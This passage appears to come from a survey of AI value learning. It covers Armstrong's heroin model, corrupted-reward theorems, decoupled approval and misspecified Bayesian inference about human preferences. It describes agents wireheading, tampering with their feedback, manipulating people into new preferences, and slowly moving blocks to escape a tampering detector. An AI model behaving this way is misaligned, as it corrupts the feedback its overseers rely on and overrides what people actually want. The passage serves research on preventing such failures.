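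He had already given a formal version of this argument in *Heroin model*, a post written in response to a conversation with Taylor. The agent in the model can force heroin on a person or leave them alone, and then observes how strongly the person seeks or avoids the drug. It has one joint prior over what people want and what they do, treats the person's preferences as a historical fact that it can't change, and assumes that people are rational.

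At first the agent assigns a 45% probability to the person disliking heroin and 45% to the person strongly disliking it. Forcing the drug on them is worth less than −1.15, and leaving them alone is worth more than 1.15, so it leaves them alone. Then it learns that people who have been forced to take heroin desperately seek more, while people who haven't mildly avoid it. If people are rational, the only available preference that explains both facts is that the person strongly likes heroin if someone forces it on them and mildly prefers to avoid it otherwise. On Armstrong's scale, forcing the drug on the person now scores 2 and leaving them alone scores 1, so the agent forces it on them.

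Knowing more about human behaviour has made this agent worse. It can't discover its mistake by watching people, because a sufficiently complicated preference can make any behaviour look rational. If it had assumed that forced heroin overrides what a person wants, it would not have treated the later craving as evidence about their original preferences.

Unlike the chess agent, this agent reaches its conclusion about the person before it acts, and it doesn't force the drug to get a convenient answer. It conserves expected evidence but is wrong about what the person wants. Armstrong's example therefore shows that using one model does not prevent the harm, but it does not refute Christiano's point that a single model removes the motive to steer the evidence. The error is in the assumption that connects behaviour to preferences, which Armstrong later called a bridging assumption.

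A commenter on *Heroin model* found a gap in the calculation. Suppose that being forced to take heroin is worth 1,000 less than Armstrong assumed, whatever the person does next. The person would still seek more of the drug afterwards, because the loss would be the same either way. But forcing it on them would now score −998 instead of 2, so the agent wouldn't do it. The behaviour the agent has observed is consistent with both cases, so its decision depends on the prior.

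Armstrong replied that he had meant the desperate search for heroin to be evidence of a high reward. The commenter pointed out that it could equally be evidence of how bad it is to go without, and Armstrong agreed that this was a good point. The commenter suggested looking at whether people try to bring the situation about or prevent it. A rational person who would benefit from being forced to take heroin should ask for it beforehand. If the person did neither, the agent could treat the two situations as equally good and would have no reason to move them from one to the other.

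### Which design common practice resembles

In practice, developers usually train language models with something closer to the split design. They first train a reward model to predict which answers people prefer. They then freeze it and train the language model, called the policy, to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. *URPO* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes this as the typical arrangement in large-scale training. It calls one drawback "competence mismatch", because the policy keeps improving while the model that judges it stays the same.

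This is close to Shah's smart actor and fixed estimator. The policy doesn't need an explicit forecast like B, because training reinforces whatever scores well. If the reward model overrates certain answers, training can push the policy toward them without the policy planning to deceive anyone. A stronger judge may help. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) found benefits from using judges even larger than the policy.

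Unlike C, the frozen reward model does not learn from the policy's answers, so the policy can't lead it to a new conclusion about what people want and can only exploit the mistakes it already has. Everitt and Hutter (2018) consider an agent that judges its plans by a reward predictor trained only on past data, and ignores how later changes to the predictor would affect its own behaviour. Such an agent has no direct incentive to corrupt future data, but it also can't use what it knows about people to correct the predictor. If the agent has worked out that people object to stealing but the predictor hasn't learned this yet, the agent may steal anyway.

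The motive to steer the predictor could return if developers collect new comparisons of the policy's answers and retrain the reward model on them, because an answer that misleads a rater in one round would then affect the rewards in the next. An agent that planned across several rounds could benefit from this, but a policy trained only on the current round's scores would not.

Using one network for everything doesn't necessarily solve the problem. In Lu and colleagues' alternative, a single language model writes several answers, scores them itself and learns from those scores. Its answering and scoring can improve together, but nothing ensures that the scores form a Bayesian posterior or account for the model's own influence on the evidence. They also train the model on outside preference data, because a model that relied only on its own judgements might learn to exploit flaws in those judgements.

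*AssistanceZero* comes closer to the design that Christiano and Shah had in mind. One network predicts both the human's next action and the goal, and the assistant uses both predictions to plan. The network learns both from the same simulated games, in which the simulated human acts on the goal the network must infer. With enough training, the two predictions should therefore be consistent. Since they are separate outputs, they may still be inconsistent in places, and a planner could exploit the difference. A real player may also behave differently from the simulated one. The assistant would then misjudge both what the player will do and what it means, but it would lack the accurate forecast that made manipulation worthwhile in Taylor's example.

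## Whether the feedback can reveal its own corruption

An agent that uses the same model to predict and interpret feedback has no motive to falsify that feedback. But the feedback can still be false for other reasons, and the agent may be unable to tell. In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) studied when an agent can learn the true reward from a signal that may be wrong. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its sensor, which then reports the maximum reward. In another, a program that learned to play a boat-racing game in 2016 lost every race but collected points by circling a lagoon and repeatedly hitting the same targets.

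### A signal that is wrong in particular places

Their model, the corrupt reward decision problem, gives each state s a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1. The agent sees only the observed reward,

R̂(s) = Cₛ(R(s)),

where Cₛ is the corruption function for that state. In an honest state, Cₛ returns the true reward unchanged. In the shower, it returns 1 whatever the true reward is. The model treats software bugs, broken sensors and deliberate wireheading alike, as states in which the two numbers differ.

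This error is harder to correct than random noise because it depends on the state. Suppose a reward is always 0 or 1 and a sensor flips it 10% of the time, wherever the agent is. If the readings for some action average 0.74, the true average must be (0.74 − 0.1) / 0.8, or 0.8. *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) describes earlier work that generalises this correction to any number of reward values, provided the designer can estimate how often each value turns into each other value. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* (2026) covers the case where an adversary chooses the false readings, but only a limited fraction of readings are false, so repeated visits still give the agent mostly accurate ones. In the shower, more readings don't help because every one is false in the same way.

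Everitt and colleagues measure an agent's performance by its regret, which is how much less true reward it collects than an agent that knew the environment from the start. They use the highest regret across all the environments the agent might be in.

### Why the agent needs some assumption about the errors

In their first theorem, they prove that if any true reward and any corruption are possible, every agent's worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent. They call this a "no free lunch" theorem, after similar results about search methods.

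The proof pairs each environment with a mirror image. If a state is worth R(s) in the original, it is worth 1 − R(s) in the mirror image, and the corruption function changes so that the agent sees the same signal in both. The agent therefore behaves identically in both, so if it collects a true reward of G over t steps in the original, it collects t − G in the mirror image. Let M and m be the most and the least true reward that any agent could collect in the original over those steps. The agent's regret is then M − G in the original and G − m in the mirror image. These add up to M − m, so the larger is at least (M − m)/2.

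The robot does badly by staying in the shower if the shower's reward is false, and by baking cakes if the cake reward is false and the shower really is as good as it seems. The signal gives it no evidence for one possibility over the other.

Everitt and colleagues therefore add assumptions that should make the problem much easier. The designers may know that some states are safe, such as those in the laboratory where they built the agent. At most q of the remaining, risky states are corrupt. The agent can reach and stay in any state, and it never gets trapped. At least half of the risky states have a true reward of 0.5 or more. The assumptions don't limit how large an error can be, so a corrupt state may appear to have the maximum reward when its true reward is zero.

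### Treating the reward as evidence is not enough

Under these assumptions, Everitt and colleagues compare two Bayesian agents. One maximises the observed reward it expects. The other maximises the true reward it expects and uses the observed reward only as evidence, as Russell recommends. They prove that there are sets of environments in which both agents have a worst-case average regret of

1 − 1/n

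per step in the long run, where n is the number of risky states. With ten risky states, that is 0.9 out of a possible 1. The proof needs only two corrupt states.

The reward maximiser fails because it goes wherever the signal is highest. The second agent fails because, once it has visited every state, its only evidence is the reading in each state. Some reading will be the best sign of a high true reward according to its prior, and it will settle in a state that gives that reading.

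Suppose the ten risky states show readings of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and the agent thinks each reading has an 80% chance of being honest. If it expects a corrupt state to be worth 0.55 on average, the expected value of a state that reads 1 is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.55 = 0.91, and that of a state that reads 0.9 is 0.83, so it settles in the state that reads 1. But the same ten readings would appear in a world where that state is really worth 0.1 and the state that reads 0.1 is really worth 1. In that world the agent loses 0.9 on every step and never finds out. An agent that distrusted perfect scores might prefer a reading of 0.9, but then the corrupt state could be the one that reads 0.9.

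Everitt and colleagues conclude that using the reward as evidence is "no magic bullet". But the theorem concerns the worst case. If the agent's prior is accurate, it will earn about 0.91 a step on average, and no other plan would do better. The theorem also doesn't show that the agent has a motive to corrupt anything. It would leave the shower at once if it learned that the reading was false, while the reward maximiser would stay. So the result doesn't undermine Russell's argument about motives, but it shows that an agent without the motive can still end up in the shower.

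### An assistant that misreads its supervisor

Researchers disagreed about whether assistance games avoid this problem, since an agent in such a game may never receive a reward signal. Everitt and colleagues answered with a small example that has two states. The agent can go to either one, or wait and let the human's action decide. The human prefers state 1. The agent sees the human's actions correctly in state 1 but misreads them in state 2, so when the human tries to leave for state 1, the agent sees an attempt to stay.

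The human's attempts to leave succeed half the time. The agent has two explanations for what it sees in state 2:

- The human prefers state 1 and is trying to leave, which works half the time. The agent is misreading the action.
- The human prefers state 2 and is trying to stay, which works half the time. The agent is reading the action correctly.

Both explanations predict that the agent will see the human try to stay and end up in state 1 half the time. Waiting in state 1 doesn't help, because the human's actions there don't affect which state comes next and so reveal no preference between the two. If the agent starts with a 10% belief that it is misreading the human, that belief will still be 10% after a thousand observations. If the preferred state is worth 1 and the other is worth 0, the agent expects 0.9 per step in state 2 and 0.1 in state 1. It therefore stays in state 2 permanently,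 and the human gets nothing.

This agent has the correct explanation among its hypotheses and follows Bayes' rule. It fails because no evidence separates the two explanations.

A reader of the example objected that the agent can move from state 1 to state 2 but the human can't, and that the agent's false belief about state 2 might do no harm if both had the same options. Everitt replied that the problem only requires the agent to be able to stay in state 2, since it could arrive there by chance. The example depends on the human's actions in state 1 carrying no information about state 2.

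Another objection was that the example relies on a faulty observation. The objector thought a more natural example would have a human who acts against their own preferences, or a simple automatic system that the agent mistakes for the human. Everitt answered that a misreading is plausible, because small changes to an image can make a neural network misclassify it. He agreed that one could model a person influenced by drugs or propaganda in much the same way, but he had wanted an example that worked even with a rational human.

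Everitt and colleagues infer that highly intelligent agents in assistance games may be prone to wireheading, because they may find states where all the evidence points to a very high reward. They also note that this example took much more work to construct than the shower example, so these agents may be less vulnerable than reinforcement learners. The example suggests that such an agent could wirehead by accident. The agent values state 2 because it believes the human does, and it has no interest in being misinformed.

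### Judging a state from somewhere else

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only while it is in that state. If a shower breaks a robot's reward sensor, the robot's only evidence about the reward of being in the shower comes from the broken sensor. Everitt and colleagues propose decoupled feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state while it is in another. For example, the robot could be in the kitchen when it asks somebody whether it should spend its day in the shower.

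They illustrate the benefit with two states, each worth 0 or 1, of which at most one is corrupt. In both states, the agent receives feedback that state 1 is worth 0 and state 2 is worth 1. If either value were wrong, both states would have to be corrupt, which the agent can rule out, so it can infer the true rewards with certainty. An ordinary reinforcement learner would receive feedback about state 1 only in state 1 and about state 2 only in state 2. From the same two values, it could rule out only one of the four possibilities, that state 1 is worth 1 and state 2 is worth 0, and three would remain.

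In general, the agent can learn the true reward of every state if, for each one, at least one of these conditions holds:

- The agent can get a report about it from a state that is known to be safe.
- The agent can get reports about it from more than 2q states, where q is the largest possible number of corrupt states.

The second condition works by majority vote. At most q of the reports are false, so more than q are true, and the true ones all agree. Everitt and colleagues prove that under these conditions, the average regret of the agent that maximises expected true reward falls to zero in the long run.

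The proof shows that learning is possible, not that it is fast. It has the agent wander at random until it has heard about every state from every other, and it bounds the expected time by

4D × |A|²ᴰ × |S|³,

where |S| is the number of states, |A| is the number of actions and D is the longest average time needed to get from one state to another. With ten states, four actions and a D of 5, the bound is about 21 billion steps. An agent that explored sensibly should need far fewer.

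Everitt and colleagues use the two conditions to compare ways of teaching an agent what people value.

| Source of feedback | What it tells the agent about | Does it meet the conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rewards | The current state only | Only if no state is corrupt |
| A person's actions, as in inverse reinforcement learning | States that the person could soon reach from here | Often not |
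| Stories, such as news, novels and films | Any state that a story can describe | Plausibly, since the agent can hear stories in many places |
| Occasional careful evaluation by a person | Any state the person is asked about | Plausibly, if the evaluation takes place somewhere safe |

The two-state assistance game fails because the only evidence about which state is better comes from state 2, the corrupt state. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining several sources of evidence, as people do when they learn from pleasure and pain, watching others, stories and their parents.

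The comparison assumes that errors depend on where the agent is, not on what it is asking about. This assumption fits a broken sensor, but not a supervisor who is wrong about showers wherever the agent is, or a collection of stories that share a prejudice, because every report would then contain the same error and the majority would be wrong. Everitt pointed out a similar problem with letting the agent trust an estimate only once several sources support it, since one could replace the corrupt state in his example with a cluster of corrupt states that agree with one another.

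The theorem also assumes that the agent can't spread the corruption. Everitt and colleagues leave open what happens if it can, for example by building a delusion box around itself. The box would go wherever the agent went, so no state would be safe from corruption.

Their experiments don't test decoupled feedback. They placed ordinary learners on a grid of 25 squares, where one corrupt square had an observed reward of 1 and a true reward of 0. In one version, four other squares had a true reward of 0.9. After a million steps, Q-learning had an average observed reward of 0.92 and an average true reward of 0.01. A learner that chose its actions more randomly reached a true reward of 0.11. The best agents, which reached about 0.7, used quantilisation, which means choosing at random among the options that look good enough.

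### Decoupled feedback in a trained agent

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, tested the idea on neural networks. Their agent learns from approval, a rating of an action that accounts for its long-term consequences, so the agent only has to choose the highest-rated action at each step. To get these ratings, it picks two actions independently at each step, carries out one, asks the supervisor to rate the other, and learns only from that rating.

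Suppose the supervisor rates working at 1 and tampering at 0, and tampering adds 10 to whatever rating arrives next. An agent that asks about the action it has just taken sees a 1 for working and a 10 for tampering, so it learns to tamper. Now suppose the agent chooses which action to ask about independently of the action it takes, and tampers half the time. The extra 10 is then added to half of the ratings for each action, so the ratings average 6 for working and 5 for tampering, and the agent learns to work. Uesato and colleagues prove that this holds whenever tampering shifts every rating by the same amount, because a shift unrelated to the question cancels out of the average update.

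An experiment tested this in a simulated three-dimensional world where the agent collects apples. The world stores the feedback as the distance between two blocks, which the agent can push. Each small apple is worth 1, and a large one behind a locked door is worth 10.

| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true score |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty when a detector spots tampering | 84% | 1.2 |
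| Approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on true rewards that it can't alter | 6% | 14.8 |

Much of the improvement comes from approval alone, because an agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to look for the blocks and tampers only when it comes across them. Decoupling then cuts the remaining tampering by more than half. With the policy gradient method, tampering falls to the rate of an agent that has nothing to gain from it. The detector failed because the agent learned to move the blocks a little at a time, which let it tamper unnoticed in 46% of episodes.

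The supervisor in these experiments was a network that had learned the task from the true rewards, so its ratings were far more reliable than a person's might be. Uesato and colleagues also consider their assumption about tampering too strong for many real settings. It fails for what they call "self-aggrandizing actions", which raise the supervisor's ratings only when it is asked about those same actions. For instance, an agent might persuade its supervisor that persuasion is good.

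In the example above, suppose tampering adds 10 only to ratings of tampering. An agent that tampers half the time then receives average ratings of 5 for tampering and 1 for working, so decoupling no longer stops it from learning to tamper. If it tampers less than 10% of the time, the average for tampering is below 1, and training makes tampering rarer still. This fits the researchers' suspicion that the method may still work if the agent seldom takes such actions.

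This agent is not Bayesian and doesn't estimate whether its feedback is corrupt. Uesato and colleagues regard that as a practical advantage because neural networks are poor at estimating their own uncertainty. The drawback is that, unlike Russell's agent, this one doesn't try to protect its feedback and only lacks a reason to manipulate it.

### Rewards that no observation reveals

Asking about a state from elsewhere helps only if some possible observation depends on the answer. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, studied this condition in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards*. An imperceptible reward is one the agent doesn't see when earning it. For example, someone who donates to prevent malaria in Africa usually never sees the person they saved, but somebody could go and check.

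Kosoy begins with an agent that has two actions and does not know which of two hypotheses is true. Under one hypothesis it should always take the first action, and under the other it should always take the second. Every observation is the same whatever the agent does, so it can only guess which hypothesis is true, even though it has unlimited time and nothing irreversible can happen.

To exclude such cases, Kosoy defines a state by what the agent would observe after every possible course of action. Situations that no experiment could tell apart count as the same state and must have the same reward. Kosoy proves that if such a reward function is also continuous and averages correctly over lotteries, some experiment is certain to end and gives an estimate of the reward that is right on average.

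The agent may lose reward by running the experiment. In one of Kosoy's examples, an agent uses levers to shape scrap metal into paperclips inside a closed box. It can open a shutter to look, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the paperclips. The agent should look now and then to find out which levers work, and keep the shutter closed the rest of the time. In another example, a robot has to sort gold and silver balls by weight. It can see which balls are gold, but until it has weighed some it doesn't know whether gold is heavier than silver. Kosoy proves a limit on how much such an agent loses while it learns, provided that it can see which state it is in, that it can't do anything irreversible, and that the experiments take a limited time on average.

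Everitt's two-state game doesn't meet Kosoy's definition, because its two explanations predict the same observations whatever the agent does but disagree about which state is good. The same is true of the world and channel hypotheses when the learner never sees the true reward and the hypotheses differ only in what people want, not in what people would say or do. An agent restricted to Kosoy's reward functions would avoid these puzzles only because it couldn't have the goals that create them.

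That can exclude reasonable goals too. Kosoy describes a robot bodyguard that could save someone by blocking bullets with its body. If the robot observes nothing after its destruction, every outcome in which it is destroyed looks the same to it, so its reward can't depend on whether the person survived. Kosoy suggests that an outside adviser might help the agent handle such cases, but leaves the proof for later.

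### Correcting a faulty reward with comparisons

A designer who already has a flawed reward function can add a second source of feedback to correct it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the original function and learn a correction, g:

repaired reward = original reward + g.

The method trains an agent on the current reward and compares its behaviour with that of a reference agent, which may be mediocre. A judge says which behaviour is better in each pair. The method is designed to leave the original reward unchanged where it ranks a pair correctly. If the ranking is wrong, the method favours lowering the reward for the worse behaviour over raising it for the better one. It then trains a new agent and repeats the process.

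In one of the four test tasks, the agent has to water tomatoes on a small grid. A sprinkler on one square makes all the tomatoes look watered when they aren't, much as the shower makes the robot's work look finished.

| Task | What the original reward encourages | Comparisons per round |
|---|---|---|
| Watering tomatoes | Standing at the sprinkler | 361 |
| Controlling cars in traffic | Blocking a slip road so that traffic on the main road moves faster | 361 |
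| Giving insulin | Saving money at the expense of the patient's health | 1,521 |
| Setting pandemic restrictions | Keeping strict lockdowns when few people are infected | 6,241 |

After two rounds, the repaired rewards produced better behaviour than every alternative in three of the tasks and matched the best alternative in the traffic task. One alternative was to learn a reward from comparisons alone. In the tomato task, 1,800 comparisons produced an agent that stayed on a single tomato square. The judge had always preferred runs that visited more tomato squares, so the learned reward function rewarded every step the agent spent on a tomato square.

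Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, once the agent's behaviour stops changing, it is at least as good as the reference agent's. The proof assumes that the judge makes no mistakes and compares every relevant pair. The behaviour may still be far from the best possible. In one of their examples, the agent moves from a bad option to one better than the reference agent's. The judge agrees it is better, so the method makes no further corrections and the agent never reaches an even better option that the original reward undervalued.

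The method needs fewer comparisons than its rivals, but it still needs hundreds or thousands per round, which is a lot to ask of people. In the experiments, a program compared runs by their true reward, with some random error, so its judgments reflected which tomatoes were actually wet. A person judging the same runs by how the tomatoes looked would prefer those with the agent at the sprinkler, and the comparisons would confirm the original mistake.

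## Whether the assumed model of the human is good enough

A judge who wrongly thinks the sprinkler has watered the tomatoes will mislead any learner that takes their comparisons at face value. A learner that knew how the sprinkler affects judges could allow for it. To treat feedback as evidence, a learner needs this kind of knowledge, expressed as a likelihood that relates what people say and do to what they want. If none of the learner's hypotheses describes how the feedback arises, its model is misspecified. Bayes' rule still gives it a posterior, but the posterior can put very high probability on something false.

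### Where a Bayesian with a false model ends up

Using the prior and accuracy from Taylor's drug example, suppose a learner gives a 40% probability to a person liking a drug and assumes that the person's answers are right 80% of the time, whatever has happened to them. The person actually dislikes the drug, but once drugged, they say "yes" nine times in ten. They have received it for some unrelated reason, and the learner asks ten times and gets nine "yes" answers and one "no".

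Each "yes" multiplies the odds that they like the drug by 0.8 / 0.2, or 4, and the "no" divides them by 4. The prior odds were 2 to 3, so the posterior odds are

(2/3) × 4⁹ / 4 = (2/3) × 4⁸ ≈ 43,700 to 1.

The learner went wrong by counting ten effects of the drug as ten independent reports of what the person wants. It had no aim of deceiving anyone, and it didn't steer the answers. Before asking, it expected its belief to stay at 40% on average, as the conservation of expected evidence requires.

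Berk (1966) proved in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* that, under certain conditions, as such evidence accumulates, nearly all the posterior probability ends up on the available hypotheses closest to the truth, even if the model is incorrect. If the model is correct, the only such hypothesis is the truth itself.

The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If an observation x really has probability p(x), and a hypothesis gives it probability q(x), the divergence of the hypothesis from the truth is

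D(p‖q) = Σₓ p(x) × log₂(p(x) / q(x)).

The divergence is zero if the hypothesis gives every observation its real probability, and it grows as the predictions get worse. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) show in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* that after a long series of observations, the hypotheses with the smallest divergence receive most of the posterior because they give those observations the highest likelihood. After n independent observations, the odds of one hypothesis against another have typically changed by a factor of about 2^(nd), where d is the difference between their divergences.

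| Hypothesis | Predicted chance of "yes" | Divergence from the real chance of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| The person likes the drug | 80% | 0.05 bits |
| The person dislikes the drug | 20% | 1.65 bits |

Both predictions are wrong, but the first is much closer. The difference is 1.6 bits per answer. After ten answers it is 16 bits, which multiplies the odds in favor of the first by 2¹⁶, or about 65,500.

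Two hypotheses can also be equally close to the person's actual behavior, and Berk showed that the posterior then need not settle. If the drugged person said "yes" exactly half the time, each answer would multiply or divide the odds that they like the drug by 4, with equal probability. The learner would keep drifting between near certainty that the person likes the drug and near certainty that they don't.

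With enough answers, the learner's data could show that its model of the human is wrong. Nine "yes" answers out of ten are unremarkable if the learner expects eight. After a thousand answers, it would have heard about 900 instead of 800, which would be extremely unlikely under its model. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses the learner already has, so the designers would have to add a separate test of whether any of them fits the data.

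Even a model that fits the data well can be wrong about what the person wants. If the learner also estimates how accurate the person's answers are, it can explain the data perfectly by assuming either that the person likes the drug and is right 90% of the time, or that they dislike it and are wrong 90% of the time. Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans have argued more generally that machine learning is good at predicting what it observes but offers less assurance about the hidden quantities in its models.

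Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, extended Berk's result to learners whose actions affect what they observe, and therefore which hypothesis is closest. They look for combinations of behaviour and belief in which the behaviour is the best response to the belief, and the belief is the closest fit to the evidence that the behaviour produces.

The drug example has two such combinations if the person says "yes" only 20% of the time when sober. A learner that withholds the drug becomes sure that the person dislikes it and keeps withholding it, while one that supplies the drug becomes sure that the person likes it and keeps supplying it.

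In one of Esponda and Pouzo's examples, the learner is a human instructor who praises good performances and criticises bad ones. The quality of each performance is a matter of chance, so the next performance is usually better after a bad one and worse after a good one. An instructor who overlooks this will infer that criticism improves performance and praise worsens it. An agent with a correct model may hold false beliefs because experimenting would sacrifice too much reward, but an agent with a misspecified model can keep them even if it never stops experimenting.

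### Why behaviour and simplicity do not reveal preferences

Armstrong used an example to show how much a bridging assumption has to cover. If someone orders Sichuan hot pot, praises it, comes back for more and recommends it to friends, that is good evidence that they like it. The same behaviour is very weak evidence if they owe money to the mobster who owns the restaurant and sometimes cooks there. Their praise is also suspect, for a different reason each time, if the owner is their boss, their probation officer or their child. Armstrong thinks a prior over preferences is of little use without rules for such cases, and that finding those rules is almost the whole problem.

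A learner might be expected to work out the rules for itself, given enough data. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argued that it can't do so from behaviour alone. They imagine a learner that already knows a person's policy, π, meaning what the person would do in every possible situation. The learner has to divide this policy into two parts:

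- The reward function, R, is what the person wants.
- The planner, p, is how the person turns wants into actions, including all their biases and mistakes.

A planner p and a reward function R fit a person if p(R) = π, where π is the person's policy. Any reward function fits with some planner, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce π anyway. So even complete knowledge of someone's behaviour doesn't rule out any account of what they want.

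Suppose, as in *Heroin model*, that a person mildly avoids heroin when left alone and desperately seeks it after someone forces it on them. All of these accounts predict exactly that:

| How the person chooses | What the person wants |
|---|---|
| Rationally, until the drug takes over | To avoid heroin |
| Always rationally | To avoid heroin, unless someone has forced it on them |
| Always as badly as possible | To have heroin, unless someone has forced it on them |
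| By fixed habit | Nothing |
| By doing whatever brings an immediate reward | To do whatever they would do anyway |

Armstrong and Mindermann argued that a prior favouring short programs does not favour the sensible account over the others. A program for any fitting pair needs only one more short instruction, "apply the planner to the reward function", to produce the policy, so no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. A program for the policy needs only a few more instructions to produce either of the last two accounts in the table, so those two are among the simplest available.

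A similar trick starts with a planner and reward function that together fit a person's behaviour, flips the sign of the reward function, and has the planner minimise where it used to maximise. The new pair predicts the same behaviour and is about equally simple, so a preference for simplicity can't distinguish what someone wants from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjectured that the sensible account is likely to be more complicated than these, because it has to specify the size of each bias. In one experiment, irrelevant numbers affected what people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Cultures also differ over what counts as rational. The argument about simplicity requires a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the correct account is very short.

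More observation doesn't help, because the learner already knows everything the person would do. Taylor had noticed this difficulty in the 2016 discussion under Armstrong's post. For example, people might like apples, or they might not and irrationally act as if they do. A broad enough prior will include the correct explanation, but even unlimited data may not single it out.

People nevertheless judge each other's wants and mistakes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they did not learn from observation. Designers could try to give these assumptions to a learner, but the obvious source is what people say about themselves, which is also behaviour the learner would have to interpret. Gorman and Armstrong (2022) note that irrelevant changes in how options are presented can affect what people choose, so choices alone are not enough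 to infer their preferences either.

Another source of evidence is the process that produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker with Bob and matching a bet with a strong hand. She may want the money and expect to win because of her cards. Or she may want to flatter Bob by losing, and expect to lose because he seems confident. She makes the same move in either case, but her reasoning differs and her goals are opposite. A learner that could inspect her reasoning might tell which goal she had, provided it knew what each part of that reasoning referred to.

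### Preferences with conditions attached

The second account in the table is the type that worries Armstrong most, in which the person likes whatever someone forces on them. In the 2016 discussion, he gave the example of threatening someone with a gun and asking them to report that they are maximally happy. A sensible model would treat the report as a lie, but a model that assumes people are always rational and truthful would conclude that the person enjoys being threatened.

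Designers can't simply exclude reward functions with conditions, because many ordinary preferences have them. People want food when they are hungry, and a patient may want an operation only if they have consented to it. Armstrong pointed out that an agent that has the patient's goal and knows the operation would help has a reason to talk the patient into consenting. This can look like rigging, even though the goal is fixed and may be legitimate.

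An agent may act on a strange conditional preference even if it thinks the preference very unlikely. Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent that can either leave a person alone or override their behaviour so that they pursue some new aim. Under what they call the "twisted" reward function, the person then really wants that aim. Suppose the values are as follows:

| | Ordinary reward function (95% likely) | Twisted reward function (5% likely) | Expected value |
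|---|---|---|---|
| Leave the person alone | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.500 |
| Override their behaviour | 0.48 | 1.00 | 0.506 |

Overriding is slightly better because the agent chooses the new aim and can look for one that is easy to satisfy and does little damage by ordinary standards. This strategy resembles that of the agent that covered its camera as a hedge while it kept working.

Such problems come from assuming that people are rational, not from Bayes' rule. Armstrong thought being Bayesian made them worse, because a designer could program a non-Bayesian learner to infer nothing from what people do under coercion. But a Bayesian learner can also disregard such behaviour if its likelihood allows for coercion.

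Shah conceded most of this in the 2020 exchange. He agreed that a complicated enough reward function can account for any behaviour, so designers must be careful with the prior and the updating rule. He also agreed that updating over all reward functions on the assumption that people are rational would be "very strange and probably unsafe". He still held that the resulting failures would not be rigging, because the agent would be pursuing a wrong goal that it believed was right.

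Charlie Steiner, another participant, thought the heroin story applied better to ordinary inverse reinforcement learning than to assistance games. In an assistance game, the person knows what they want and is trying to communicate it, so if a second dose were best for them, they would find a way to indicate this beforehand. Armstrong accepted that assistance games are slightly safer, because the person can say "don't give me heroin". But he thought this would make little difference with a superintelligent agent, which could already predict when people would say such things and would still have to decide what their words meant.

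Armstrong argued that before such an agent could realise that people can be pushed into endorsing things they would rather avoid, it would have to know what they would rather avoid, which is what it is trying to learn.

By the end, the two disagreed more about what to call the danger than about the danger itself. The distinction still matters in practice, because an agent that rigs its learning needs a different objective, while one that misreads people without rigging anything needs a better model of them. Changing the objective to an assistance game will not provide that model.

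### Preferences that change or do not yet exist

Even a good account of how people express their preferences may not be enough if those preferences change. Armstrong imagines someone who feels sick at the thought of eating strawberries and truthfully says they wouldn't enjoy them. The agent knows that after a few tries, strawberries would become their favourite food. It makes a mild case for trying them, and the person gives in and is glad they did.

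Most people would find this acceptable, but it would be a disaster if the food were heroin. An agent that prevented every change of taste would also be objectionable, since it would stop people from learning anything new about what they like. The designers therefore need an assumption that separates good changes from bad ones. Armstrong doubts that gentle argument differs much from force when the agent is powerful enough to predict which argument will succeed.

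An assistance game treats the human's reward as fixed, so it can represent someone who would have liked strawberries all along but doesn't know it, but not someone who comes to like them during the game. Shah suggested that a policy optimal in the game might therefore be suboptimal in the real world, and thought its behaviour there would depend on how it generalised to unfamiliar situations.

More fundamentally, there may be no fixed fact about human values to learn. In a discussion of Armstrong's work on learning processes, one commenter distinguished optimists about value learning from pessimists. Optimists think people's values are already settled when the agent starts, so the agent only has to discover them. Pessimists think people's deepest values don't exist yet, because people construct them by reflecting over time. If the pessimists are right, a model in which values come first and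 cause behaviour is wrong from the start.

Another participant objected that the values must already exist in some sense, since they are implicit in the process a person's brain is carrying out, and asked why the person should otherwise care what their later reflection concludes. The first commenter replied by distinguishing narrow values from ambitious ones. Narrow values, such as having a nice time now or staying in control of one's AI systems, already influence behaviour, so an agent could plausibly infer them from it. Ambitious values, such as a view of how the universe should be in the long run, may emerge only at the end of reflection, too late to have caused the behaviour the agent observed.

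Christiano's argument that a Bayesian has no motive to manipulate assumes that people's preferences were settled before the agent first acted. If an ambitious value is instead the outcome of future reflection, the agent may be able to influence it. Learning that value is then more like learning what will be in an envelope in an hour than learning what is in it now.

One response is to have the agent learn how people want to deliberate and then help them do it. In the 2016 discussion, Christiano said this seemed to be Russell's view, though he warned that he may have misunderstood it. The agent would then be learning a narrower preference that probably exists already, rather than a value that may not exist yet. But it would still need to distinguish deliberation that people endorse from deliberation that it has corrupted.

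### How much error the inference tolerates

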